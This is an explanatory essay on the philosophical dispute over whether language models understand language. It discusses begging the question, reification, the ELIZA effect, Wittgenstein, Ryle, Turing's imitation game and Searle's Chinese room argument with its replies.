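# The reification fallacy in arguments about machine understanding, and the comparison with ELIZA

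## What the dispute is about

The dispute over machine understanding is about whether a computer program can understand the words it takes in and puts out, or the things those words are about. Until a few years ago, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly agreed that no existing program did. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe how that agreement broke up when large language models arrived. Some researchers came to believe that these models truly understand language, though not yet as well as people do, while others believed that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The models have changed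 a great deal since then, but better models do not by themselves settle what is possible in principle.

In a typical disagreement, somebody asks a language model why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer. The model answers that both spoons are at room temperature, and that metal feels colder because it carries heat away from the hand faster. A believer in machine understanding says the model understood the question, while a sceptic says it only matched patterns in its training text. The believer asks what observation could distinguish understanding from pattern matching.

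The sceptic could propose a harder test, such as asking which spoon feels hotter in a sauna, or ask to look at the model's internal workings. Or she could reply that no observation would help, because whatever the model wrote, it would still only be matching patterns. Critics often accuse people who give this last reply of defining understanding so that no machine could have it, and of treating "real understanding" as a thing beyond everything an understander can do. They rarely, if ever, use the name "reification fallacy".

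Sceptics can point to ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that answered typed remarks by matching keywords and rearranging the user's own words. Although the program was simple, people came to believe that it understood them. Researchers now call people's tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify the ELIZA effect. Mitchell and Krakauer report that sceptics see the same effect in anyone who finds understanding in a language model.

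A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on a huge collection of writing to predict missing pieces of text. Chat systems are language models trained further to answer in the ways users want.

### Begging the question

Begging the question is the fault of arguing from a premise that nobody would accept unless they already accepted the conclusion. A stock example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, concerns capital punishment. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but some people think that executing a criminal is murder and others think it is justified killing. Somebody then argues that capital punishment is murder and is therefore wrong. The conclusion is true if the premise is, but the disagreement was about whether execution is murder, and the arguer has only assumed that it is.

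In a cruder version, the premise restates the conclusion. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately made up an example in which someone argues that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be perfectly free to express his sentiments.

Because the logic is valid in both cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts begging the question as an epistemic fault, not a logical one. The argument gives nobody a new reason to believe its conclusion. Lander University's *Petitio Principii* (the Latin name of the fallacy) calls it a dialectical failure, meaning a failure in arguing with somebody. The term is helpful because whether a premise is fair can depend on the audience.

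A sceptic might argue that no language model understands, because only conscious beings understand and no language model is conscious. A listener who already thinks, on separate grounds, that understanding requires consciousness will not object to the first premise. But someone who believes that models understand may reject it, and although it may be true, he can fairly ask the sceptic to argue for it. The believer would also be assuming what is in dispute if he defined understanding as giving good answers and concluded that a model with good answers understands. That argument would give the sceptic no reason to change his mind.

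### Reification

Reification is the conceptual error of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing with its own existence and effects. For example, a card player who has lost six hands in a row says that his luck has run out, and goes home to let it build up again. "Luck" is a good word for how the hands turned out, but the player treats it as a supply that ran low and made him lose.

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the error its best-known name, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", in *Science and the modern world* (1925), and explained it as "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His main target was seventeenth-century physics, which pictured the world as bits of matter, each with a definite location at a given instant, regardless of any other place or time. He thought these bits of matter were very useful abstractions that people had mistaken for the basic facts of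 nature. "You cannot think without abstractions," he wrote, and he concluded that one had better keep checking them. So there is nothing wrong with using an abstract noun like "understanding", and any fault lies in what people go on to believe about it.

Another of Whitehead's examples is closer to the dispute about machines. Someone observes a body that is hard, blue, round and noisy. She observes nothing apart from such qualities, yet she thinks of the body as something that underlies and has them. For Whitehead, this underlying "substance" was another abstraction that people had mistaken for a concrete thing. Critics of the idea of "real understanding" make the same kind of argument. They say that apart from answering, explaining, correcting mistakes and applying ideas to new cases, there is nothing left for real understanding to be.

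The standard modern example of reification is the intelligence score. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can summarize that pattern in a single quantity, the general factor or *g*. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought it was a mistake to go from this quantity to the idea of a thing in the head that some people have more of, though the move is an easy one to make. He argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that intelligence is a reification, an argument his critic Warne (2020) recounts in *IQ Does Not Correspond to Brain Anatomy or Functioning*.

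Whether Gould was right depends on whether *g* causes the test results or is a consequence of them. *g* might be a real attribute that varies between people and causes them to do well or badly on the tests, which *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives as the most common interpretation. Or it might be a consequence of the results, roughly as a country's average income is a consequence of what its people earn and not the cause of it. Either way, *g* does not depend on one particular test. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that *g* turns up in every varied set of tests, and that the values from two quite different sets correlate highly. The same article acknowledges that the cause of the pattern is still a mystery.

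Even intelligence, the favourite example of reification, is open to challenge. To show that someone has reified it, a critic must show that no single real attribute underlies the test scores, which is at least partly a matter for research. Pointing out that the word is abstract isn't enough. The same should apply to understanding. A sceptic who takes it to be a definite inner state may be mistaken, but the grammar of the noun doesn't prove it.

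An argument can have either fault without the other. The argument about capital punishment begs the question, but it doesn't reify anything, because an execution is a concrete event. The card player's mistake is about what luck is. He reifies it, but he doesn't beg the question, because everyone at the table would agree that he lost six hands.

Arguments about machines can also commit one fault without the other. A researcher might believe that understanding is a special ingredient of brains, look for it in a language model without assuming the answer, and conclude that it is there. If the critics are right about understanding, she has reified it, even though she argues that the machine understands. A sceptic who appeals to consciousness is harder to accuse of reification, because few people would call consciousness a mere abstraction from what somebody does. But she has still assumed the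 point at issue if she offers no argument that understanding requires consciousness.

### Understanding of what, and how much

The believer said that the model understood, but not what it understood. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so a complete claim names both. The system might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it.

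The target matters more for this dispute, because "understand" may not mean the same thing for every target. Somebody who understands a word can use it properly in different settings. Understanding a theory seems to involve more, such as being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding a friend in grief plausibly takes some experience of grief, while understanding the word "bottle" requires no such experience. Chen and colleagues allow that these may be separate notions, in which case a system might understand in one sense but not in another. In the case of the spoons, the believer and the sceptic could both be right, since the believer may mean that the model understands heat conduction and the sceptic that it doesn't understand what cold feels like.

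Understanding also comes in degrees, and it can be deeper in more than one way. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws of motion understands the planets more deeply than one who knows only Kepler's laws, since Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. An engineer's understanding of bridges may be deeper than a colleague's because it remains reliable in conditions neither has met before. Someone who has eaten strawberries arguably understands them better than someone who has only read about them. A yes-or-no answer about whether a language model understands leaves out these differences.

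### What good behaviour shows

Even if the onlookers agree that the target is heat conduction, they can still disagree about how the model's good answer relates to understanding it. Behaviour is *evidential* if it is only a sign of understanding, as a cough is a sign of a cold. It is *constitutive* if understanding consists in it, as being able to swim consists in being able to do things like cross a pool without help. AI researchers usually measure understanding by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and Chen and colleagues point out that they often leave it unclear whether the scores are meant to be evidential or constitutive.

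To show why it matters, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a stored table that pairs particular times with observed distances. EQUATION computes it from the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out air friction, so on a certain test EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. "Dr Benchmark" and "Dr Decode" agree on all the facts about the programs but disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks that scores at least partly constitute understanding, and so chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks that scores are indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time.

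The constitutive view, that understanding consists in behaviour, need not lead to Dr Benchmark's odd-sounding verdict. Someone who holds this view can count what a system would do in cases outside the test. Only EQUATION can answer a question about a time missing from the list, so they too can favour EQUATION.

Teachers seldom need to choose between the two roles when they test people. A high mark in a law exam is good evidence that a person understands the law, because people who earn one tend to have knowledge and abilities well beyond what the questions cover. Chen and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind this inference may not hold for a machine.

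If understanding consists in behaviour, a difference that could never appear in behaviour is not a difference in understanding, and a sceptic who can't name an observation has lost the argument. If behaviour is only evidence of understanding, two systems might give the same answers and still differ in what they understand, just as one student can memorise a proof and another work it out, and both hand in identical pages. The sceptic is then entitled to look for evidence beyond the answers. If the believer's original question counts only what the model writes as an observation, he has assumed that understanding consists in behaviour without arguing for it.

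### Three views

Some people hold that behaviour constitutes understanding. If a model can explain the spoons, get the sauna right, correct a confused pupil and do whatever else someone who understands could do, then it understands, and the word "real" adds nothing. Most of the accusations of begging the question and of reification come from people who hold this view.

Others hold that machines lack some inner condition for understanding, perhaps consciousness or contact with the world, however good their behaviour. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle". People have bodies and associate the word with a sensation, whereas a language model can use the word but has never had the sensation, so it can only connect "tickle" with other words. If that is right, fluent talk about tickling is at best evidence of understanding, and it may be very poor evidence when it comes from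 a machine.

A sceptic can also require neither of those conditions and hold that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers. On this view, a program that finds the reply about the spoons in a stored list doesn't understand heat, but one that works it out from some internal representation of how heat behaves perhaps does. This view doesn't rule out any machine in advance. Somebody has to find out what goes on inside a particular model, and the findings may differ between models, or between questions put to the same model.

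People in all of these camps can agree that ELIZA understood nothing, but for different reasons: it couldn't have explained the spoons or much else, it had no experience of heat or anything else, and it worked by matching keywords. How far the comparison with ELIZA counts against a language model depends on which reason is right, because a system could share one of ELIZA's shortcomings without the others.

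## The charge that "real understanding" is defined to keep machines out

People who think that behaviour constitutes understanding often complain that sceptics have rigged the argument, but they mean different things by this. Some object to how sceptics define "understanding". Others object to the belief that the word names some further thing behind what people can do, or to sceptics' refusal to say how anyone could check for it. These complaints rest on different premises, so a sceptic may have a good answer to one but not to another.

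### Getting the conclusion out of the definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replied to people who thought that no machine could ever think. The first objection on his list was theological. Thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premises too. Critics accuse modern sceptics of arguing in the same way, with some other human possession in place of the soul. Their complaint goes like this:

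1. The sceptic defines understanding so that it requires some feature F.
2. The sceptic also defines F so that only humans, or only living things, can have it, whatever a machine does.
3. So "no machine understands" follows from the sceptic's definitions alone.
4. Someone who thinks that a machine might understand has no reason to adopt those definitions.
5. So the sceptic has given that person no reason to change their mind.

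An *excluding definition* of understanding is one that no machine could satisfy, whatever it did. Dictionaries once came close to supplying such a definition for thinking. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary included being unintelligent in one of its definitions of "machine", and that the Oxford English Dictionary gives "acting or performed without thought" as a sense of "mechanical". If the words are used that way, a person who said in 1950 that machines can't think was right by definition, like someone who says that bachelors are unmarried, but was saying nothing about the computer then running in Manchester.

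The meanings of words also change. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations, and by 1950 Turing had to write "human computer" when he meant one. He predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport thinks this has come true for the use of words, but that educated opinion is still divided at best. Ordinary people now talk to language models every day and ask them for advice, and most no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms.

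The change in usage undermines the argument from the dictionary, but it does little to support the belief that machines understand. People say "smartphone" without thinking that the phone is smart. Turing refused to answer the question of whether machines think by examining how people commonly use the words, because he found it absurd that a Gallup poll could then settle it.

The charge is harder to prove against an actual sceptic than against a dictionary definition, because of premise 2. A sceptic who appeals to consciousness may define understanding as requiring it, but the premise that no machine is conscious is a claim about the world, and the conclusion needs both. Even the theological argument needed a separate premise, that machines have no souls, and Turing challenged it. He granted for the sake of argument that thinking requires a soul, then asked why God shouldn't be free to give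 a soul to an elephant, if He also gave the elephant a brain good enough to use it. He then asked the same about a machine.

Turing also thought that many confident claims about what machines will never do were generalizations from experience rather than definitions. People said that no machine would ever be kind, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. He suspected that they had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. This reasoning is bad induction, but it isn't circular, and a better machine could refute its conclusion.

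He did notice one habit that is much closer to circularity. When someone described a method by which a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things, listeners were unimpressed. They thought the method, whatever it was, "really rather base" because it had to be mechanical. Someone who reasons this way will count every discovery about how a machine works against the machine.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes about learning and technology, makes a similar accusation against the linguist Emily Bender. Bender has compared language models to parrots, and to an octopus that picks up the patterns in other people's messages without knowing what they are about. She argues that nobody can learn the meaning of sentences from their form alone. Downes replies that such arguments "beg the very question they purport to prove". He thinks that if human thought takes place in a neural network,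 and not in "some magical place where meanings reside", it is a matter of probabilities too. On this view, people react to what they perceive according to how likely it is to match something they have perceived before, so a model's reliance on statistics doesn't distinguish it from a person.

This is a good answer to a sceptic whose only reason is the statistics, but it doesn't show that Bender's argument is circular. Her premise is about form and meaning, not machines. A robot with a camera and hands would have more than form to learn from, and a person who somehow had only form would fail her standard. Someone undecided about machines could accept or dispute the premise. Downes also needs a disputed premise, that brains and language models are alike in whatever way matters for meaning.

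The charge fits better where the sceptic relies on experience that nobody can detect from outside. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* discusses definitions of understanding that include the subjective experience of understanding. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has experience, so a sceptic who says that machines don't understand because they aren't conscious has made the claim "impervious to counterargument". The essay proposes another definition: a system understands if it processes information using structures that do the same kind of work as the structures critical to understanding in a human brain. With this definition, a sceptic can start from the human case without excluding machines.

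If a sceptic's definitions leave a machine no way to qualify, then the sceptic's denial that machines understand only reflects those definitions, and it gives a believer no reason to change their mind. The argument from circularity therefore doesn't show that any machine understands. It also doesn't show that the sceptic's definition is a bad one, because there may be a separate reason for adopting it.

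A sceptic can also avoid the charge by setting a standard and leaving open whether machines will meet it, as Rapaport does. He thinks that present language models lack much of what intelligence requires, such as plans of their own and a model of the world that they actually use. But he offers his list of what they lack as research goals, says that models improve so fast that some items may already be out of date, and sees no scientific reason why AI can't succeed.

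### Looking for something behind the abilities

A sceptic might define nothing and simply say that the machine does everything right and still doesn't *really* understand. The accusation is then one of reification:

1. A person who understands something can do many things with it, such as explain it, answer questions about it, notice mistakes and carry on to new cases.
2. Suppose that we have a complete account of these abilities, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.
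3. If "real understanding" named anything more, it would have to name a further item, such as a process going on behind the abilities.
4. When we say that someone understands, we aren't talking about any such item.
5. So "real understanding" names nothing beyond the abilities, and a machine that had all of them would lack nothing.

Most readers will grant the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument. The fourth needs support, and the best-known support comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines one person, A, writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another, B, looks for the rule. Suddenly B says, "Now I can go on!" B seems to have come to understand the series at that moment, so we naturally ask what happened in B.

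B may have been trying out formulas and found that n² + n − 1 gives 19 as the fourth number, and the next number then confirmed the formula. Or B may have noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Perhaps B already knew the series, or had a feeling of "that's easy!" like a quick intake of breath. Or B may have said nothing and just written the next number, 41.

Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding. The formula could occur to somebody who didn't understand it, such as a pupil who half remembers it from a textbook, and B could understand the series without thinking of any formula. Wittgenstein also doubts that the understanding is a further process hidden behind these events. Even if someone found a process that took place in every case, we would still need a reason to think that it was the understanding. And if the process is hidden,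 it is unclear how anyone knows what to look for, or how B managed to say "Now I understand" *because* he understood.

He thinks the trouble comes from picturing understanding as a mental process. A pain can go on continuously from one day to the next, and a doctor can sensibly ask when it eased, but it would be strange to ask somebody, "When did you stop understanding that word?" He points out that the word "understand" works more like "can" or "is able to".

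A sceptic could answer that understanding is a state of B's brain that produces the right answers. Wittgenstein replies that we should then be able to identify the state in two ways, by what B does and by how the brain is built. Without the second, "the state that produces the right answers" adds nothing to the fact that B gives the right answers. Science might one day provide the second, so his reply doesn't rule out looking for understanding inside a brain or a machine.

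In *Descartes' myth* (1949), the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this error a *category mistake*, which means presenting facts of one logical type as if they belonged to another. In his example, a foreigner visiting Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, then asks where the University is. The University is just the way in which everything he has seen is organised, not another building that his guide has forgotten to show him. On this view, somebody who has watched a machine explain, correct and apply an idea, and then asks where the understanding is, has made the same mistake.

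Ryle was arguing against the doctrine, which he traced to Descartes, that a person's mind is a separate thing that runs the body from inside. He wasn't writing about understanding in machines. He explicitly accepted that mental processes occur, and gave long division as an example.

The comparison with the University can't by itself show that the sceptic is making a category mistake, because there is no agreed test for one. Dancy (2014), in *Ryle and Strawson on category mistakes*, refers to "well-recognised difficulties" in Ryle's account of category mistakes and finds problems with later attempts to improve on it. The MIT course notes accompanying Ryle's chapter say it isn't completely clear what his examples have in common. A critic therefore has to show, case by case, that the sceptic has already seen everything there is to see.

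The sceptic can even use the example of the University. A town could have the same buildings, each under a different owner, with nobody enrolling students or awarding degrees. A visitor would see everything that the visitor to Oxford saw, but there would be no university, because the organisation would be missing even though it isn't an extra building.

In Ryle's cricket example, a newcomer sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. It is nobody's job, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs. But eleven players can fill all the positions without having any team spirit. Similarly, a sceptic can agree that understanding isn't something added to a machine's abilities and still ask how those abilities work together.

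The defender of the argument will say that a lack of organisation eventually shows in behaviour, as a lack of team spirit does towards the end of a losing match. If it always does, premise 2 already covers it, since the complete account includes what the machine would do in every situation. If two systems could behave identically in every situation and differ only in their organisation, the defender has to insist that the difference doesn't matter to understanding. Neither Wittgenstein's example of the series nor Ryle's example of the University settles whether it does.

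Wittgenstein poses other problems for the believer. He says that "He understands" must mean more than that the formula occurs to someone. When the formula occurs to B, it is the "particular circumstances" that justify him in saying he can go on. A sceptic could reply that a machine's circumstances are nothing like B's.

In a later example, people train pupils to read aloud as living reading-machines. A pupil at first gets the occasional word right by accident, later gets most words right, and eventually the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, since what changed was his behaviour, and "reading" here had nothing to do with any mechanism. But he treats a device differently if it turns marks into sounds, as a player piano does, because we could say that it read only after certain parts had been connected by wires.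 So even on his account, what holds for our talk about people may not apply to machines. Rapaport notes that in 1934 Wittgenstein had found the sentence "A machine thinks" somehow nonsensical, like the question whether the number 3 has a colour.

The argument proves that the phrase "real understanding" is not evidence of a hidden process. A sceptic who claims there is such a process has to describe it and explain why it should count as understanding. But the argument doesn't prove the second half of its conclusion, that a machine with all the abilities would lack nothing. The machine might still lack consciousness, which is hard to dismiss as an abstraction.

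### Asking for a test

Agüera y Arcas (2022) was a vice president at Google Research when he wrote *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* about one of Google's own models. He claims that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong. He imagines a philosopher who grants that a model talks sensibly about things that fall and break, but says it only manipulates symbols and has no sense of what falling is. He complains that the philosopher's claim is hard to argue with if no observation could count against it.

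He accepts that understanding varies a great deal. It can be shallow or subtle, and somebody's grasp of an idea may or may not be tied to the senses or to an emotion. What he can't see is how anyone would distinguish "real understanding" from "fake understanding". Until somebody can, he thinks that we should probably retire the idea of fake understanding. A stronger version of the argument, with its premises spelled out, would be:

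1. Take a machine that passes every test of understanding that a person who understands would pass. No possible observation could show whether its understanding was real or fake.
2. If no possible observation could show whether a description applies to something, then the description has no meaning when someone applies it to that thing.
3. So it is meaningless to call this machine's understanding fake.

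Agüera y Arcas doesn't state the second premise, and his "until" makes his advice more cautious than this conclusion. But the argument needs something like the second premise, because the first alone implies only that nobody could find out whether the machine's understanding was fake.

Turing came close to the stronger version in 1950, when he called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a question about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes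 of questioning.

Turing didn't offer the imitation game as a definition of thinking. A machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking and still play badly, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Rapaport goes further and reads the game as a description of how people will react to machines that seem intelligent, not a theory of what intelligence is. Turing didn't completely drop the question of whether machines can think, because he knew that some people would think his replacement unfair.

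Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing took up the most extreme form of this view, on which the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine. By that standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, so everybody would be liable to believe that they alone think, which is solipsism. Turing observed that people don't go on arguing about this but adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

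Turing didn't believe that Jefferson would go so far, and he offered him a test that universities already used, the oral examination or *viva voce*, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate really understands something or has only learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet, which begins by comparing somebody to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. A recording of someone reading a sonnet couldn't answer such a series of questions.

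The oral examination shows that the term "fake understanding" has a good use. A candidate who recites a proof but can't answer the second question has fake understanding, and the examiner has detected it. Agüera y Arcas can agree, because he says that teachers test their students, and researchers their models, for understanding of a concept, but that he doesn't know how to test the "realness" of feelings. So he has reason to reject the term only when it is applied to understanding that passes every test.

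Opponents reject the second premise, even for that kind. Whether something is true is a separate question from how anyone could tell, and Rapaport separates the two for intelligence when he asks how its nature relates to the ways of detecting it. Suppose an old woman dies alone. She either was or wasn't thinking of her sister in her last minute. Nobody will ever know which, but the sentence "She was thinking of her sister" has a clear meaning. The premise also has trouble meeting its own standard, because it is hard to imagine an observation that would show that untestable descriptions are meaningless.

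A defender might answer that the woman could have told someone, so we at least know what the evidence would have been like, while nothing comparable exists for a machine that has already passed every test. This helps a little, but a sceptic can say that he knows from his own case what it is like to understand a sentence, and that he is asking whether the machine has *that*. It is hard to convince him that his question is meaningless.

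The better reply doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. If no possible observation bears on whether the machine really understands, then no observation supports the claim that it doesn't. The sceptic can say only that nobody knows, which is what Nonzero says about understanding when its definition includes experience. To say more, he has to produce some evidence. But once he allows evidence to count, the question is open to investigation, and he can no longer dismiss in advance whatever a machine does. This is enough to refute someone who claims both that no test could reveal real understanding and that machines certainly don't have it.

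The charge doesn't defeat a sceptic who has evidence other than behaviour, and Turing's comparison with other people helps less than it seems to. Hardly anyone demands to be another person before crediting that person with thoughts, but we have more to go on than how other people behave. They have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and each of us knows from our own case that understanding can accompany such a brain and upbringing. A language model has neither, so a sceptic can doubt that it understands and still accept that his friends do, without becoming a solipsist.

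Turing thought that most supporters of the argument from consciousness would abandon it rather than be forced into solipsism. He passed over this middle position, perhaps because he was in a hurry to persuade. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant the paper less as "a penetrating contribution to philosophy" than as propaganda.

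The evidence from likeness has a weakness of its own, since each person can check it directly only in their own case. It also doesn't show which of the things people share matters. It could be the brain, the body, a childhood among other people, or something a machine could also have. A sceptic using this evidence against machines has to pick one and defend the choice. The philosopher John Searle tried to do so, and he accused his critics of begging the question themselves.

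## The case that an inner condition is missing

Searle thought the missing condition was the brain's power to produce mental states that are about something, as a wish for chocolate is about chocolate. Philosophers call this feature *intentionality*. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a computer could never have it just by running a program, however good the program was. He was arguing against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and does so because of the program. He did not object to using computers only as a tool for studying the mind.

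Searle answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a machine could think, since human beings are machines and they think. He expected that a good enough man-made copy of a nervous system would think too, and he allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. Because he didn't define understanding in a way that excluded machines, he needed an argument for why a program isn't enough for it.

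### The Chinese room

The programs John Searle knew best came from Roger Schank's group at Yale and answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions because it held the sort of information people have about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that it understood the stories.

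Searle tested the claim by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its characters with those in the first. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. Then they pass him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the rules the program and the characters he hands back his "answers".

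In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well. Yet he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. Since his answers are equally good in both languages, their quality can't account for the difference in understanding.

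Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, since it would have nothing he lacked in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this into a short argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false.

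According to strong AI, anything that runs the program understands, so a single exception would refute it, and Searle has to supply one. Most of his critics grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but many deny that the man is what we should examine for understanding.

### The systems reply

These critics say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and his scratch paper. A processor is also only one part of a computer. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand the stories but the whole system does.

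Searle answered by putting the whole system inside the man. In this version, the man memorises the rules and all the characters, and does every step in his head. He can even work outdoors. He still has no idea which character means "hamburger". Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because the system is just a part of him.

A determined defender could say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason he could find to believe that the Chinese subsystem understands was that it gave the right answers by means of a program, and his example was meant to show that this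 isn't enough. In his words, the reply "simply begs the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese".

Searle is right about anyone who infers that the system understands from its passing the Turing test, because the dispute is about whether passing is enough. But a critic can use the systems reply more modestly, to point out a gap in Searle's argument without proving that the system understands. Searle set out to refute strong AI, so he has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and so far he has shown only that the man doesn't.

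Searle's argument that he could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese works only if a person must understand whatever any part of him understands. Jack Copeland thinks this principle is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, yet most cricketers couldn't solve one on paper. Similarly, something inside Searle might understand Chinese even if Searle didn't. The comparison is imperfect, because a sceptic could say that the part of the brain that solves the equations doesn't understand them either, but it still casts doubt on the principle Searle needs.

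The philosopher David Cole argues that Searle's failure to understand Chinese tells us little about whether running the program creates someone else who does. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but a machine that passed an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers wouldn't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, and his memories and beliefs would play no part in them, apart from his willingness to follow the rules. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle. Cole still needs another argument to show that the program creates anyone at all. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise from what the man is doing without affecting the man's own consciousness.

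One critic complained in The New York Review of Books that Searle had misread the systems reply. Nobody believes that bits of paper give the man's brain new powers, the critic argued, because the powers belong to the whole "supersystem". He compared Searle's error to a category mistake. The comparison helps to explain why "the paper and the man understand Chinese" sounds silly even if the reply is correct, just as "my neurons understand English" sounds silly even though I understand English.

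Searle also argued that the systems reply implies that too many things understand. On some level of description a stomach processes information, and one could describe it as running a program. If having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, stomachs would understand. The natural answer is that a stomach handles food while the room handles information. Searle replied that the Chinese is only squiggles to him as the man in the room, and that only the people outside see information in it. Here Searle assumes what he needs to prove, because he again treats the man's point of view as decisive, which his opponents had rejected from the start.

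So each side has begged the question at some point, by taking the system's good answers as proof that it understands or the man's ignorance as proof that it can't. The philosopher Michael Shaffer agrees with Searle that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but he thinks a better version needs only the possibility that understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. A defender of that version has much less to show, but Searle denies this possibility too.

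### What Searle makes of good behaviour

Some of Searle's critics used Turing's comparison with other people, whose understanding we also judge by what they do. Searle thought this did not address his question, which was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

Searle did treat behaviour as evidence. If a robot behaved like a human being over a wide range of situations, he thought it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it, as long as we knew nothing else about it. We do the same with apes and dogs, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. But if we found out that the robot was running a formal program, he thought we would stop attributing intentionality to it.

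Searle treats behaviour as evidence of understanding that other evidence can outweigh. This makes his position more reasonable than that of a sceptic who won't count behaviour at all. But finding a program inside the robot is a reason to stop crediting it with understanding only if programs can't produce understanding, so this part of his case is no stronger than the Chinese room argument.

### The axioms and the luminous room

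Ten years later, *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) set out the argument as a derivation. *Syntax* here means the rules for handling symbols by their shape, and *semantics* means what the symbols are about.

1. Computer programs are formal, which is to say that they have only syntax.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
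4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a machine think?* (1990), which objected to the third line. Classical AI was a research programme built on the hypothesis that manipulating symbols in the right way, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have. Anyone who assumes the third line assumes that this hypothesis is false. The Churchlands thought that the line carried "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion, which was almost identical to it. They said that the line might be true, but that Searle couldn't claim to know it.

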